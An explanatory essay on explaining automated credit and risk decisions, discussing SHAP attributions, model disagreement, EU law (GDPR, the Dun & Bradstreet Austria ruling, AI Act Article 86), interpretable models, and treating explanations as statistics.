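Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the last three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The case is clearest when the data are wrong, because the bank can hardly reply that its own model is unreliable. New information is often more persuasive in person. A student whose essay is flagged for cheating by a program can show a teacher earlier drafts, but the student must then explain why the drafts matter.

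Disagreement between models does not show how likely a particular decision is to be wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 equally good models would approve the applicant and 70 would reject her. If she should be approved, 70 are wrong, and if she should be rejected, 30 are wrong, so at least 30% are wrong either way. This figure describes the training procedure before anyone knows which model the bank will use. Once the bank's model has rejected her, the figure does not give the probability that this rejection is a mistake. The disagreement does show that the outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which may be a good reason for a person to review her case.

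These arguments concern mistaken predictions, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections. An attribution can be more useful to an applicant who complains that the bank used a feature it should not have. If an exact interventional SHAP list gives her neighbourhood a non-zero score, the model uses neighbourhood for at least some applicants. But a model's provider can influence its explanations, so a list supplied by the bank should not be the only evidence in the dispute.

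### What EU law requires

In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what that meant in practice.

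According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment of 27 February 2025, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

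A SHAP list could help with the first requirement by showing which data affected the score. It does not show how the result would have changed with different data. The company can find that out by running its model on the altered data.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under the amended text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 86*), a person may ask the organisation that used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law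 does not already provide the right, and it does not mention feature attributions.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. The Chapter III rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and set requirements for them apply only from 2 December 2027. Before the amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86. That article is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it appears to apply already. It is less clear how much anyone can claim under it before December 2027, because the right depends on the high-risk classification, whose rules do not yet apply.

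Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to the stronger kinds of evidence. Article 22 lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and express their point of view, which could include submitting new information. They also cite a recital that calls for correcting inaccurate data and minimising errors. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create rights, so a right to learn how other models would have decided is more speculative. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that such access could be expensive and expose company secrets, but question whether an organisation that cannot support challenges should automate the decision at all.

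### Using interpretable models instead

Rudin advises against using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. One proposal would bar them from certain decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin's example is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check the rules against their own record and see how correcting it would change the prediction, without an attribution.

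Ribeiro and colleagues objected in 2016 to relying only on interpretable models. They argued that such models can be less accurate, flexible or efficient, and that a linear model limited to five or ten features is unsuitable for text. Rudin's claim that accuracy need not suffer mainly concerns tables of meaningful features, such as criminal records or loan applications, so both can be right. For lending, Ribeiro's objection is weak unless the bank has tried to build a good interpretable model and failed.

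People may also misread a model they can see. Kaur and colleagues found that people over-trusted the charts of additive models as well as SHAP's. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues found that when a model was simple and visible, people were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The extra information seemed to overload them. An interpretable model therefore still needs testing, though this finding does not favour black boxes with explanations, which also give people more to read.

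Some questions also cannot be answered from the model alone. The curves of an additive model show how a prediction would respond to a change in a feature, but not whether the model would disadvantage a particular group in use, which also depends on who applies. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, use this example to argue that people should ask which questions a model or an explanation can answer, instead of whether it counts as "interpretable" or an "explanation".

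### Treating explanations as statistics

Bordt and colleagues propose treating explanations as statistics. Just as an average reduces a set of incomes to one number, SHAP reduces a model, a data distribution and an input to a short list of numbers. In their terms, a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an idea people already have and the connection is clear. A low error rate has an interpretation because it means the next prediction will probably be right. The smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision also has one.

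Feature attribution methods are all meant to show which features are important, but their answers differ so much that Bordt and colleagues think the methods generally lack a shared underlying concept. They contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent.

This argument shows that the methods do not share an interpretation, but each could still have its own. The mean and the median of a set of incomes often differ, and both are useful because people know what each one measures. SHAP has a similarly clear meaning for additive models. For models with interactions, we can still say exactly what SHAP averages, but it is much harder to name an everyday question that someone could answer with that average.

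Bordt and colleagues are more convincing in their practical advice. They recommend that anyone proposing an explanation method say which specific questions it answers, and that auditors checking whether a model is fair use a measure of fairness rather than infer the answer from attributions. They also doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust, which was LIME's original purpose.

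People may misread a measure even when its correct interpretation is stated. Bordt and colleagues cite the p-value, the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. Statisticians agree on this definition, but people often take the p-value to be the probability that there is no effect. SHAP scores are more complicated, so people would probably still misread them even if every chart had a correct caption.

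The proposal may soon get more attention. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, has announced a talk by von Luxburg on the AI Act for 9 December 2026 in Paris. According to the abstract, most widely used post hoc explanations are informative only if the model is already simple, which casts doubt on their use for complex models in legal contexts. Von Luxburg suggests adding concrete, valid interpretations to the explanations.

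Other researchers think explanations should suit each audience, or resemble the reasons people give for their own decisions. Bordt and colleagues consider the resemblance to human explanations superficial and expect most explanation methods to be useful mostly to experts. That view is reasonable for developers' tools, but people such as the rejected applicant have a legal right to an explanation. A correct caption for her might read: "Averaged over all the orders in which your details could be added, your debt lowered your predicted chance by 0.20 compared with past applicants. This does not show what a smaller debt would have changed." She could understand both sentences and still not know whether paying off part of her debt would get her the loan.
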